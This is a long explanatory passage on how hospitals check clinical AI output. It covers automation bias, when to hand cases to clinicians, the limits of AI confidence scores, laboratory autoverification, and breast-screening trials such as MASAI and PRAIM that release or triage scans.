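The most obvious remedy for anchoring is to have clinicians reach their own judgment before they see the AI's. Amoei and colleagues recommend this, or having the clinician and the AI judge in parallel, with disagreements going to an independent second clinician. The AI should not see the clinician's answer first either, because it may repeat the clinician's mistakes instead of catching them. Amoei and colleagues cite an analysis of 58 cases from a randomised trial in which the model repeated all of the clinician's diagnoses in 48% of cases when it answered second, compared with 3% when it answered first.

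But judging first may reduce the AI's benefit. The abstract of *Human-AI teaming in healthcare*, a meta-analysis, reports larger gains when clinicians saw the case and the AI's output together than when they judged first. In the randomised trial that supplied the 58 cases, the order made little difference to accuracy. Bentegeac and colleagues report that physicians scored 85% and 82% in the two arrangements, compared with 75% using conventional resources and 90% for the AI alone.

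These findings are compatible. If an AI is usually right, clinicians who defer to it more readily will score better on average, even if they catch fewer of its errors. Judging first is therefore more attractive for finding the AI's mistakes than for helping doctors with difficult diagnoses. It also takes the clinician as long as working without AI, so a hospital short of doctors could probably use it only for selected cases or a sample.

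Reminding clinicians to think more carefully has had mixed success. Amoei and colleagues cite a trial in which teaching medical students "cognitive forcing", a set of techniques for questioning a first impression, did not reduce diagnostic errors. Explaining the AI's output may not help either. *From model failure to system harm* describes a randomised study of 457 clinicians in which systematically biased AI cut diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 percentage points, and image-based explanations did not significantly reduce that loss.

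Warnings about a particular case look more promising. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a randomised trial in which 72 physicians with AI training diagnosed six written cases with ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations, three of which contained planted errors. Half the physicians also saw two cues: ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, and a rating of each recommendation, shown as a number and a traffic-light colour. The rating was averaged from three language models of different families. Physicians who saw the cues scored 7.6 points higher than those who didn't, though the true gain could plausibly be anywhere from 1.4 to 13.9 points.

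The trial tested the cues together, so it can't show which one helped. The case rating seems more likely to have helped, since it shows the physician where to look. Liu and Wu's reminders, which also responded to the individual case, worked better than a general statement of responsibility. But a rating from other language models can't flag every error, because those models may miss mistakes they would also make.

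General warnings may also help, although the evidence is less direct. *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition* describes an experiment in which 175 university students pretended to be clinicians and classified tissue samples for an invented disease. The warnings made them less likely to adopt the AI's bias. Doctors who already have firm views about AI may respond very differently from students with no medical training.

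Hospitals could also plant errors among real cases to see whether reviewers notice. If reviewers caught 50 of 100 planted errors, the hospital could estimate their catch rate at between about 40% and 60%. If 10,000 cases already contained 100 real errors, planting 100 more would double the error rate, which might keep reviewers more alert. The hospital would have to make sure no planted error reached a patient. It would also have to check a sample of overrides separately, because reviewers who knew about the test might start rejecting correct decisions. The test would reveal little about errors nobody had thought to plant.

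Requiring written reasons could make reviewers think, but if doctors must justify only their overrides, accepting the AI becomes the easier choice, as it was for the endocrinologist with the disputed thyroid nodule. Asking for a short reason for some acceptances too would reduce that imbalance but take more time. A workload limit, such as the maximum per shift in the European Data Protection Supervisor's checklist, would give reviewers that time but lengthen the queue unless the hospital hired more reviewers.

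None of the trials described here tested planted errors as a routine check, written reasons or workload limits in a working clinic. The trials of case warnings, responsibility reminders and the order of answers all used written cases. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* tested giving doctors AI suggestions during live conversations, but the consultations were simulated. Strong and colleagues found that only 11 of 140 studies focused on putting AI into practice.

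A hospital that wants to know whether its own reviewers help therefore has to measure it. Amoei and colleagues propose an audit in which clinicians record their diagnosis before seeing the model's, and experts then judge both against a reference standard. Showing that the two sets of errors are independent takes many cases. With the error rates in their example and a strict limit on overlap, a clinician and a model whose errors were independent would pass only 3% of audits of 1,000 cases and 60% of audits of 20,000. Few hospitals could have experts judge 20,000 cases, so most would have to pool their results with others that use the same model in the same way.

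## Can the cases that need a person be picked out in advance?

Review by exception gives reviewers fewer cases and more time for each. But nobody reads the cases that the system releases, so it can work only if most errors are in the flagged cases.

### How good the flags have to be

In the earlier example of 10,000 decisions with 100 errors, reviewers who check everything and catch half the errors miss 50. A system could instead flag 1,000 cases for review and release the other 9,000. If the flagged cases contain 80 of the errors and reviewers catch 75% of those, they remove 60 and leave 40, which is better than checking everything. If the flagged cases contain only 50 of the errors, about 62 remain at the same catch rate, which is worse.

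Ignoring wrong overrides, review by exception leaves fewer errors when:

share of errors flagged × catch rate on flagged cases > catch rate when all cases are checked

The table shows how many of the 100 errors remain under review by exception. Checking every case leaves 50.

| Errors among the 1,000 flagged cases | Reviewers catch 60% of them | Reviewers catch 75% | Reviewers catch 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
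| 50 | 70 | about 62 | 55 |
| 80 | 52 | 40 | 28 |
| 100 | 40 | 25 | 10 |

When the flags miss half of the errors, even perfect reviewers can only match a full check that catches half.

Reviewers may well catch a larger share of errors when they see only flagged cases. Errors make up 8% of flagged cases in the good scenario, against 1% of all cases, and people miss a smaller share of targets when targets are common. Reviewers could also spend ten times as long on each case for the same total hours. But flagged cases are probably harder than average, and if reviewers catch 60% of the errors in them, 52 errors remain in the good scenario, slightly more than after a full check.

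Wrong overrides strengthen the case for reviewing only the exceptions, because reviewers can't spoil correct decisions they never see. If they wrongly override one in 200 correct decisions, checking everything adds about 50 errors, which cancels the benefit. Checking 1,000 flagged cases adds about five. Even with the poor flags, checking only flagged cases then leaves about 67 errors, compared with about 100 if reviewers check everything. This advantage shrinks if reviewers overrule the system more readily when they know it flagged a case as uncertain.

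### Grounds for a flag

A system can flag a case for several reasons, and each of them misses something.

| Ground | What triggers the flag | A case it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Low confidence | The system gives its own answer a low score | The system confidently mistakes a haemoglobin result for an HbA1c result |
| Unfamiliar input | The case looks unlike the data used to build the system | An ordinary lisinopril request from a patient whose high potassium result is in another hospital's records |
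| High stakes | An error could do serious harm | A low-risk antacid that interferes with the patient's thyroid medicine |
| Fixed clinical rule | The case meets a written condition, such as high potassium with lisinopril | A newly discovered drug interaction that nobody has added to the rules |
| Disagreement between models | Two or more models give different answers | A tumour that all the models miss |
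| Patient's request | The patient asks for a person | A dangerous approval that the patient has no reason to question |

Selecting cases by rules or by stakes doesn't depend on the AI detecting its own mistakes. But somebody has to foresee the danger, and a broad rule sends many safe cases to the reviewer. Holding every request for a blood pressure drug would stop the lisinopril patient's request, along with thousands of safe ones.

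Flagging cases where models disagree can also send too many to a person. In *Answer or Defer?*, Sabbaghziarani, Ghazvinian and colleagues (2026) gave eight open-weight models single images from brain MRI scans and asked whether each image contained a tumour or other gross abnormality. When an image did contain an abnormality, an average of 3.6 models found it, and all eight found it in fewer than 1% of these images. A hospital that accepted a positive finding only when every model agreed would therefore send nearly all correct positive findings to a radiologist.

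Combining grounds for flagging a case helps to the extent that they miss different errors. If two grounds each flag 60% of the errors and miss errors independently, together they flag 84%. If they miss mostly the same errors, the total may be barely above 60%, and reviewers still have to read the extra false alarms.

### Weighing an error against a review

Handing a case to a person is called **deferral**, and engineers have long had a rule for when to do it. *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation* (2026) traces the idea to work C. K. Chow published in 1970. In its general form, Chow's rule is to defer when the expected loss from the machine's answer exceeds the expected loss after human review plus the cost of the review.

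To apply the rule to a prescription renewal, a clinic would first estimate the chance that the AI is wrong in this case and multiply it by the harm an error would do. It would then estimate the harm that would remain after a doctor's check and add the price of the doctor's time. If the first figure is larger, the doctor should see the request. When reviewers make no wrong overrides, this simplifies to:

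defer when chance of error > cost of review / (catch rate × harm from an error)

If a review costs $4 and catches half of all errors, and the clinic values the harm from an error at $1,000, any request with more than a 0.8% chance of error should go to a doctor. If an error would do only $50 of harm, the cut-off rises to 16%. A request with a 5% chance of error should therefore go to a doctor in the first case and straight to the pharmacy in the second, a difference that a single confidence threshold for every drug doesn't take into account.

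The rule needs a believable estimate of the chance of error. **Calibration** is how closely a system's confidence matches how often it is right. A well-calibrated system that assigns 90% confidence to each of 1,000 answers gets about 900 of them right.

Choosing cases for review takes more than good calibration, because the scores also have to rank wrong answers below right ones. A system that is right 90% of the time and states 90% confidence in every answer is perfectly calibrated, but its scores can't be used to tell which answers are wrong. Sabbaghziarani and colleagues point out that rescaling scores to improve calibration leaves their order unchanged, so it can't help a threshold separate right answers from wrong ones.

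Researchers usually judge the ranking by sorting past cases by confidence and releasing them in order, starting with the most confident. At each point, they record the share of cases released and the error rate among them. Plotting the two gives a **risk–coverage curve**. If the scores are useful, the error rate falls as the system releases fewer cases.

*MedJev* (2026) reports such a pattern for a medical-image model on 36,286 test examples. The model was right in 62% of all cases, but among the 14% where its confidence was highest, it was right in 93%. *RadAnnotate* (2026) reports a smaller trade-off for a system that labels the contents of radiology reports. Automating 90% of the reports gave a score of 0.86 to 0.87 for matching the reference labels, and automating 54% to 63% raised the score to between 0.91 and 0.92. A hospital can choose what share of cases to automate, but there may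 be no share that is both safe enough and worth the trouble.

### Learning where the clinician is weak

A confidence threshold doesn't account for how well the reviewer would do. If an image is too blurred for the AI, a radiologist may be unable to read it either, in which case deferring takes time without improving the answer. A method called **learning to defer** models both the AI and the reviewer, and sends the reviewer the cases they are more likely than the AI to get right.

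The best-known medical example is CoDoC, which researchers at Google, DeepMind and other institutions developed. Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues (2022), in *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis*, presented it as a preprint, and Nature Medicine published the final version in 2023. CoDoC leaves the diagnostic AI unaltered and learns when to use it:

1. Researchers collect past cases with the AI's confidence score, the clinicians' verdict and the true diagnosis, for example from a biopsy.
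2. For each level of the score, CoDoC estimates how often the AI and the clinicians were right. It smooths the estimates across neighbouring scores, because a few cancers could otherwise distort them.
3. It finds the range of scores in which the clinicians had the advantage, given how the users weigh missed disease against false alarms.
4. In a new case, it defers to clinicians if the AI's score falls in that range and otherwise uses the AI's answer.

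The largest test used mammograms from 25,856 women in the UK, 414 of whom had cancer confirmed within 39 months. Two readers normally interpret each UK mammogram, and a third may settle a disagreement. Compared with that process, CoDoC produced 25% fewer false positives, found as many cancers, and cut the clinicians' workload by 66%.

At another setting, CoDoC detected 71.0% of the cancers instead of 67.6%, or about 14 more. The share of healthy women it correctly cleared fell from 96.1% to 95.1%, which implies about 250 more false alarms. The researchers classed the lower rate as no worse than the usual process because they had allowed a margin of five percentage points, but a screening service might consider it worse.

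For tuberculosis, CoDoC reduced false positives by 5% to 15% with three of five commercial systems that read chest X-rays. For the other two, the researchers showed that no deferral rule based on the confidence score could have significantly improved the results. Learning to defer works only if the AI and the clinicians fail on different cases and a score indicates which cases those are.

Later research on breast screening supports the general approach. The systematic review *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, by Roy, Sossavi and Molière, concludes that using AI to sort mammograms consistently halves radiologists' workload without compromising detection. Replacing the second reader with AI may save less work, because some of it can shift to the people who settle disagreements.

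Deferral in this literature can mean passing a case to another model instead of a person. *ConfTriage* (2026) describes a language model that assesses lung nodules and refers doubtful ones to a specialist image model. A hospital that buys a system with a "deferral" feature should ask who or what receives the cases.

### How clinicians respond to a deferral

The CoDoC researchers took the clinicians' verdicts from existing records, which assumes that a clinician who receives a deferred case will read it just as they would have without AI. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption on 259 American clinicians in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*.

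Each clinician read nine written cases of patients in hospital with acute respiratory failure, and decided whether to treat each patient for three possible causes: pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. They handled three cases without AI and six with it. Some clinicians saw every AI prediction. For the others, the system hid its wrong predictions and a few right ones, and displayed a message that it was deferring to the clinician. The table covers the decisions for which the system would have hidden its prediction.

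| | No AI | AI prediction shown | AI defers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments that clinicians missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments that clinicians gave | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Deferral got rid of the extra unneeded treatments but not the extra missed treatments. Although the clinicians had confirmed beforehand that a deferral was not an opinion about the patient, some may have taken a missing prediction as a sign that the disease was absent, or given more thought to the diseases for which the AI did show a prediction.

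The experiment made deferral easier than it would be in practice, because the researchers used the true diagnoses to find the AI's errors and hide them. A real system would also leave some errors visible. But experience with decision support tools may help. Missed treatments rose by 13 percentage points among clinicians who had never used one in practice, and by only 2 among those who had. That comparison was exploratory, and the experienced group also included more physicians, so it can't show that experience caused the difference.

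So the hospital in the worked example can't assume a 75% catch rate on flagged cases just because reviewers have more time. The wording of the flag also matters, because "Potassium result missing" gives the reviewer something to look for, while a deferral with no reason given may suggest that there is nothing to find.

### Can language models tell when they are wrong?

CoDoC learned from scores produced by specialised image systems. With a general language model, the easiest signal to use is the confidence level it gives with its answer. Evidence from 2026 suggests that this stated confidence is informative but usually too weak to justify releasing many medical decisions without review.

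Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, tested 16 AI systems on 750 audits of patient records. One question was whether an intensive care patient had developed acute kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. The researchers used half of the cases to choose a confidence threshold for each system and the other half to test it. They wanted statistical confidence that the AI and its reviewers together would get at least 76% of the audits right, which is a low bar for medicine. Results for five of the systems were:

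| System | Right on all cases | Right on its most confident half | Share sent to a reviewer to reach the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 75.7% | 83.7% | 21.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 75.7% | 83.1% | 22.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.5% | 83.7% | 29.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.8% | 79.2% | 39.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70.9% | 74.5% | 100% |

Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4 were almost equally accurate, but GPT-5.4 needed a third more review because its confidence predicted its errors less well. Gemini 3.1 Pro used only five different confidence values, so the only workable threshold was one that sent every case to a person. Even the best systems were wrong in about one in six of the cases they were most confident about. With a target of 85%, every system needed a person to review more than 90% of cases.

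These figures assume that reviewers get 90% of the flagged cases right, but the researchers did not measure reviewers' accuracy. Opus 5 would still have met the 76% target with reviewers who were right 69% of the time, but another system, GPT-5.6-Luna, would have needed reviewers who were right 89% of the time. Clinicians miss errors so often in experiments that a scheme needing 89% accuracy could easily miss the target.

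Scan-reading gave worse results. Sabbaghziarani and colleagues tried every possible confidence threshold on 1,206 images from patients treated for glioma, a type of brain tumour. No threshold kept errors among the released answers to 5% for any of the eight models. At a limit of 10%, one model could release answers for 24% of the images, and the others for 2.5% at most. The researchers chose these thresholds after seeing the right answers, so a hospital would probably do worse with the same models.

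The models in that test were fairly small, and the strongest current ones may do better. The right answers also came from outlines drawn on full scans rather than a radiologist's reading of each image, so some apparent errors may have been reasonable. But the four models that the researchers retested on clearer cases still could not meet the 5% limit. *Confidence Estimation for Financial Vision-Language Models in Chart and Document Understanding* (2026) reports a similar result for models that read financial charts and documents, where almost nothing could be automated at a 5% limit.

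Training a model to state its confidence more accurately can help. *Just how sure are you?* (2026) describes a medical image model that, after such training, flagged 10.6% of cases, which included 49.8% of its errors. More than nine in ten flagged answers were wrong, so reviewers would have spent little time on correct ones. The figures also imply that about 11% of the unflagged answers were wrong. If reviewing every case would catch half of the errors, reviewing only the flagged cases would catch slightly fewer, even with perfect reviewers, but would require only about a tenth as many reviews.

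### The confident error

The main weakness of review by exception is that it misses errors that trigger no flag. When low confidence is the only reason for a flag, wrong answers the system is sure of go unreviewed, and such answers are common. *Confident but Unreliable* (2026), an earlier test of models on brain MRI, found that their average stated confidence on wrong answers was between 82% and 97%. The newer test found that one model, Gemma-4-12B, was 97% confident on average both when it correctly reported an abnormality and when it reported one that wasn't there. The models also missed small lesions much more often than large ones, but their confidence hardly changed with lesion size.

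More capable models also make confident errors. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) tested models from six leading laboratories on questions outside medicine. In the harder version of the test, the models gave 167 wrong answers and stated a confidence of about 80 or more on 120 of them. Sending only answers with a confidence below 80 to human reviewers would therefore have caught at most about 28% of the errors.

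One reason is that confidence can reflect the type of question more than the evidence. Khanmohammadi, Thind and Ghassemi (2026), in *Adapt or Calibrate?*, replaced medical images with unrelated photographs and looked at the answers that stayed the same. On the one benchmark where they report this result, none of the trained confidence estimators gave those answers a lower score, even though the model no longer had the patient's scan.

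Reviewers can't discover confident errors from the flagged cases. Two systems might each flag 1,000 of 10,000 cases, including 50 errors, but one might release five more errors among the unflagged cases and the other 50. Reviewers would see the same number of cases and make the same number of corrections with either system, so they couldn't tell which one they were working with. A hospital therefore can't use the number of errors its reviewers caught to work out how many the system released.

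To tell them apart, someone has to look at the cases the system released. A random check of unflagged cases does this directly, and Grow Therapy includes one in its supervision of its AI coach for that reason. Reviewers should preferably judge each case before seeing the AI's answer, because automation bias may otherwise hide the same errors again. A second model can also screen the released cases, but this only adds another flag.

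Later outcomes are the other source of evidence. A cancer diagnosed a year after a clear scan, or an emergency admission after a renewal, may reveal an error that both the AI and a reviewer would have missed. But outcomes arrive slowly, as the 39 months of follow-up in the UK mammogram data show. They are also incomplete when patients move or go to another hospital, and some harm is never traced to the decision that caused it.

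### When the patients or the software change

A threshold that works in a brain tumour clinic may fail in a hospital that scans people with headaches, because abnormalities are rarer there. When 70% of images showed abnormalities, 17% of Gemma-4-12B's positive findings were wrong. Sabbaghziarani and colleagues calculated that 81% would be wrong if only 10% of images showed abnormalities and the model stayed equally good at recognising them.

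Testing on the wrong patients can favour the worst system. On scans of healthy volunteers, the model InternVL2.5-8B made so few errors that it met the 5% limit without deferring any cases to a person, but it had missed more than half of the abnormalities in the glioma patients.

The number of flagged cases may not show that a model is making more errors. *Just how sure are you?* reports that, with one method of eliciting confidence, a model's scores had much the same distribution on two sets of questions, although its accuracy was 70% on one and 23% on the other. A confidence threshold would have flagged a similar share of both. Ordinary software monitoring may not reveal the problem either, because a model's performance can decline after its data change while measures such as processor and memory use look normal (Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde, 2026, *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps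 and ML Production*).

Statistical guarantees have the same limitation. A well-chosen threshold can, with high probability, keep the error rate among released cases below a limit, but only if future cases resemble those used to choose the threshold. *OmniMed-Jev* (2026) cites evidence that such guarantees are weaker than they appear when the clinical setting changes.

An update to the model can invalidate a threshold as easily as a change in patients. If the new version assigns 95% confidence where the old one assigned 85%, a 90% threshold will let cases that used to go to a person skip review. Chatrath and colleagues therefore require a new test after any material change to the system or the population.

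Khanmohammadi and colleagues show why the test has to be local. Releasing every answer with a confidence of at least 0.8 exceeded a 20% error limit in 12 of the 28 combinations of model, dataset and scoring method where any answers were released. Retraining the confidence score on checked local cases helped a lot. On one set of questions about scans, five models taken together could release 37.6% of their answers within the 20% limit when 500 checked questions were used to retrain the score and another 500 to set the threshold. They could release only 6.8% when all 1,000 were used to set the threshold. Nothing the researchers tried could meet a 5% limit.

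### Who gets flagged

A model with good average results can still fail to flag particular patients for review. *An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction* (Lechuga López, Shamout and Rudner, 2026) tested models that used intensive care records and chest X-rays to predict 25 conditions. The main model's average calibration error was only about 2 percentage points overall, but it was 49 points among patients who had the condition in question. The model often gave these patients a low probability of disease with high confidence, so a confidence threshold would have let their cases through without human review.

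Part of this gap is unavoidable. If a model correctly gives 100 patients a 10% risk, ten of them will have the disease, and the model will look badly wrong about those ten. But deferral also performed poorly. On average, the model was slightly worse at telling sick patients from healthy ones after the least certain cases were removed, when it should have been better. The problem was greatest for conditions on which the model was badly calibrated, many of them rare. Giving rare conditions more weight in training improved calibration but did not reliably fix deferral.

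The study compared conditions, not ethnic groups or ages, but flags can also miss a larger share of errors in any of these groups. A hypothetical hospital has 9,000 patients from a majority group and 1,000 from a minority. The AI makes 90 errors in majority patients and flags 80 of them, but makes 20 in minority patients and flags only five. Overall, it flags 77% of its errors, but about one in 67 minority patients has an error that nobody reviews, compared with one in 900 majority patients.

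A simple random check might include too few minority patients to reveal this, so the hospital would have to check a larger share of their released cases. It should also count how many correct decisions the system flags in each group. Patients the system flags too readily get more human attention but wait longer for a routine prescription.

### Thresholds set by staffing

Under Chow's rule, the risk in each case determines how many cases go to a person. A busy service may be tempted instead to flag as many cases as its reviewers can handle. This changes how much the service is willing to spend to prevent harm, even if nobody decides to change it.

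With the earlier figures, a clinic that values the harm from an error at $1,000 should review every renewal with more than a 0.8% chance of error. If it raises the cut-off to 5% because it is short of doctors, it is acting as if it valued that harm at only $160. If it raises the cut-off only on busy days, a patient who applies on a busy day may get less protection than an identical patient who applies on a quieter one.

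Suppose the service in the worked example can review only 500 of its 1,000 flagged cases. It chooses the 500 with the lowest confidence, which contain 55 of the 80 flagged errors. If reviewers catch 75% of those 55, about 59 errors remain instead of 40. Checking every case and catching half the errors would leave fewer, at 50.

Sending all 1,000 cases to reviewers who have time for 500 isn't a good answer either, because hurried reviewers would probably catch fewer errors. Chatrath and colleagues' method avoids the problem by setting the reliability target first, then calculating how much review it requires. A service that can't provide that much review can hold the extra cases until someone is free or use the AI for fewer patients. Both options make some people wait, but managers can see the queue, unlike the errors that a higher threshold lets through.

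## What happened when tests and scans were released without individual review

Hospitals already release many results that no specialist has looked at. Medical laboratories have done so for decades, using fixed rules instead of AI, and some breast screening programmes now let AI decide how many radiologists read a scan. Reports of this work usually give the amount of reading saved, but that saving can come from having one radiologist read a mammogram instead of two, or from having nobody read it, which leaves the woman dependent on the software. A trial in which a radiologist reads every scan can't show that it is safe to leave some of them unread.

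### A potassium result in the laboratory

The lisinopril patient's high potassium result came from a hospital laboratory, where software probably decided whether a specialist had to see it before release. Laboratories call this **autoverification**. If the result was 5.8 millimoles per litre, somewhat above the usual range, and the patient's previous result was 4.4, the software might have checked it like this:

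1. It confirms that the analyser's recent quality-control tests and calibration were normal.
2. It looks for instrument flags, such as a warning about the sample or a value outside the range the analyser can measure reliably.
3. It checks the sample for burst red blood cells. These cells hold a lot of potassium, so damage during sampling can make a normal result look high.
4. It compares 5.8 with the laboratory's limits for automatic release, and with the "critical" values that call for urgent action.
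5. It compares 5.8 with the previous 4.4, which is known as a delta check. The rise is 32%.
6. It checks that the result is consistent with others from the same sample.

*The effect of auto-verification on turnaround time* describes a laboratory that runs all its rules at once. If a result breaks any rule, it goes to a specialist along with the name of that rule. The 5.8 result would probably fail the range limit or the delta check. The specialist could then inspect the sample, ask for a new one or release the result as genuine.

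*Combined strategy of knowledge‐based rule selection and historical data percentile‐based range determination* describes such a system at Zhongshan Hospital in China, with 359 rules for 60 tests. A report had to pass every rule that applied to it. Only four tests, including potassium, had rules for critical values.

In the published examples, laboratories release about four-fifths of results without individual review. *Design and evaluation of a LIS-based autoverification system for coagulation assays* reports that 79% of 83,699 blood-clotting samples passed in the second half of 2017. Each of the four tests passed more than 90% of the time, but the system held the whole sample if any one of them failed. *Establishment and application of autoverification system for HbA1c testing* reports pass rates of 79% to 84% for four versions of an HbA1c system.

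The pass rate depends on choices the laboratory makes. In the HbA1c study, a delta check that allowed a relative change of up to 8.5% passed 98.8% of results, while one that allowed an absolute change of up to half a percentage point passed 95.4%. Experienced operators reviewed the samples that one version of the system held back and agreed with the flags, but their review does not show how many errors were among the samples it released.

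Some errors pass every rule. If a nurse puts the lisinopril patient's label on another person's tube and that person's potassium is 4.5, the result passes because it is normal, the sample is intact and the value is close to the patient's last one. Some blood tubes contain a potassium-based additive, and a trace of it in the wrong tube can raise a dangerously low potassium into the normal range. A specialist who saw only the number would probably release both results too, so restoring individual review would do little about either error, and better labelling and collection would do more.

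Autoverification is evidence for review by exception, but it removes less human judgment than the release rates suggest. The software checks whether a measurement is believable, and the doctor who ordered the test still decides what to do about the result. The rules are also written down, so laboratory staff can inspect each one and test it with made-up results. They can't do this with the criteria an AI model has learned.

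### Cervical slides that nobody looked at

In cervical screening, laboratory staff traditionally examined every smear under a microscope for abnormal cells, and most smears had none. In 1998 the FDA approved the AutoPap system, later sold as FocalPoint, to rank slides by how likely they were to be abnormal. Laboratories could archive the lowest-ranked slides, up to 25% of the total, without anyone looking at them.

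Staff read every slide the system did not archive, and the system marked at least 15% of all slides for a second human reading if the first reader found nothing wrong. In a laboratory with 10,000 slides, it could archive 2,500 and leave 7,500 for staff to read, with at least 1,500 marked for a possible second reading. US rules separately require laboratories to rescreen at least 10% of the slides that their staff have judged negative.

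These rechecks mainly tested the human readers. The system picked the most suspicious-looking slides for a second look, which is a sensible way to find missed disease but provides little evidence about the slides in the archive.

In MAVARIC, a large English trial that Kitchener and colleagues published in 2011, automation-assisted reading was 8% less sensitive than manual reading for the precancerous changes that usually need treatment. The trial covered the whole assisted process, including slides on which the computer directed staff to particular areas, so the loss can't be attributed only to archiving slides unread.

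### MASAI: one radiologist instead of two

Most European breast screening programmes have two radiologists read every mammogram, although fewer than one in 100 women screened has cancer. The Swedish trial MASAI tested whether AI could identify which scans needed two readers. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned almost 106,000 women to standard double reading or to reading with the AI system Transpara.

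The AI system Transpara gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas on the images. According to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*, one radiologist read the examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported the cancers found and the workload. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) added the final results after two years of follow-up.

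| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women recalled for more tests | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Share of cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists made 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers per 1,000 women. They recalled slightly more women, but the difference could be due to chance.

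Interval cancers are cancers found between screening rounds, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screen. They matter because a programme can find more cancers just by detecting slow-growing ones that would never have caused harm. If it is also finding dangerous cancers earlier, fewer should appear between screens. The rate was 12% lower with AI, but the results are compatible with anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. The trial therefore doesn't establish that AI reduced the rate, although ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) says it did. The researchers had decided in advance to accept a rate up to 20% higher as no worse than double reading, and the result only just met that standard.

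AI-supported reading found 76 more cancers at screening, but only 11 fewer appeared afterwards. Some of the other extra cancers would probably have been found at the next screening round, and some might never have needed treatment. The extra cancers included 23 that were still confined to where they began, although about half of these were the highest grade and so more likely to become dangerous.

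MASAI is strong evidence that a programme with two readers can safely reduce the number of readings, but at least one radiologist read every scan in the trial. Radiologists made an average of 1.15 readings per woman in the AI group, and Gommers told ecancer that the approach still needs at least one radiologist. The trial also removed a reader from most scans and gave the remaining reader the AI's marks at the same time. The marks may well have made up for the missing reader, which they can't do when nobody reads the scan.

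The same rule would look much less safe without the single reader. On past scans from Norway's screening programme, the version of Transpara used in MASAI gave its top score to 87.1% of the cancers that screening had found. If nobody had read the scans with lower scores, about one in eight of those cancers would have been missed. A newer version gave the top score to 93.5%, which would halve that number.

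*AI Screening Assistance Could Safely Alleviate a Third of Radiologists Mammography Workload*, from the Radiological Society of North America, reports a similar result in Denmark, where a screening programme found more cancers and had fewer false alarms after it introduced AI to cut the number of double readings. Andreas Lauritzen, one of the researchers, said that AI was not taking over the radiologists' work.

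In the United States, one radiologist usually reads each mammogram, so there is no second reading to cut. AuntMinnie describes a US study, led by Emily Ambinder of Johns Hopkins, in which AI assistance did not significantly change cancer detection or recalls. To reduce readings by as much as the MASAI trial did, an American hospital would have to leave some scans unread by a radiologist. Wendie Berg, a breast radiologist, told Diagnostic Imaging (2026) that neither patients nor doctors in the US were ready to accept that.

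### PRAIM: a "normal" tag on half the scans

The PRAIM study in Germany shows what radiologists find when they do read the scans that AI would clear. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, followed 461,818 women at 12 screening sites. The AI system, Vara MG, tagged the least suspicious scans as normal and had a "safety net" for the most suspicious ones. If a radiologist judged one of these to be clear, an alert showed the suspicious area and prompted the radiologist to reconsider.

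Radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without it, and recalled about as many women either way. The AI's safety net, an alert that appeared only after the radiologist had made a judgment, led them to 204 cancers they would otherwise have missed. Researchers recommend this order to avoid anchoring.

Unlike MASAI, PRAIM did not assign women at random. Radiologists chose whether to use the AI viewer, and some read the tagged scans in it and then switched to their usual software for the others. The AI group therefore had more easy cases. To adjust for this, Eisemann and colleagues gave most weight to the kinds of scans that radiologists often read both with and without the AI viewer. They reached the same conclusion using several other methods, though the evidence is still weaker than a randomised trial would give.

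The tag changed how radiologists read. Those using the AI viewer spent a median of 16 seconds on a scan tagged normal and 30 seconds on one without a tag or an alert. Part of that difference is reasonable, because the tagged scans were simpler.

Among the 154,891 tagged scans in the AI group, radiologists' suspicions led to 1,905 recalls and 20 cancer diagnoses. Reading those scans spared 20 women a missed or delayed diagnosis but also caused 1,885 false alarms, about 94 for each cancer. In the group without AI, radiologists found 25 cancers among 107,164 scans that the software would have tagged, a rate almost twice as high. They may have looked harder at scans without a reassuring label, but the numbers are small and the groups were not randomly assigned.

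Eisemann and colleagues then calculated what would have happened if nobody had read the tagged scans. Compared with the group without AI, reading would have fallen by 56.7% and recalls by 15%, and the programme would still have found 16.7% more cancers. They call the scenario "fictitious" because every scan in the study had human readers. The calculation also leaves out any cancers that both the AI and the radiologists missed, and the study did not yet have data on interval cancers.

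### Studies in which AI alone cleared the scan

AITIC, a trial of 31,301 women in Córdoba, Spain, came closer than any other large study to leaving mammograms unread. It again used Transpara, and published its results in March 2026. Scans scored 1 to 7, about 70% of the total, counted as normal without a radiologist's review, and two radiologists with AI support read those scored 8 to 10, according to Diagnostic Imaging (2026).

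Using AI to release some mammograms without individual review cut the radiologists' workload by 63.6%. Allegretto, in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*, reports that cancer detection rose from 6.3 to 7.3 per 1,000 women and the recall rate from 4.8% to 5.5%. Among about 31,000 women, that is about 31 more cancers found and 220 more recalls. The gain in detection came from ordinary mammograms. With tomosynthesis, which builds a layered image of the breast, detection and recalls stayed about the same.

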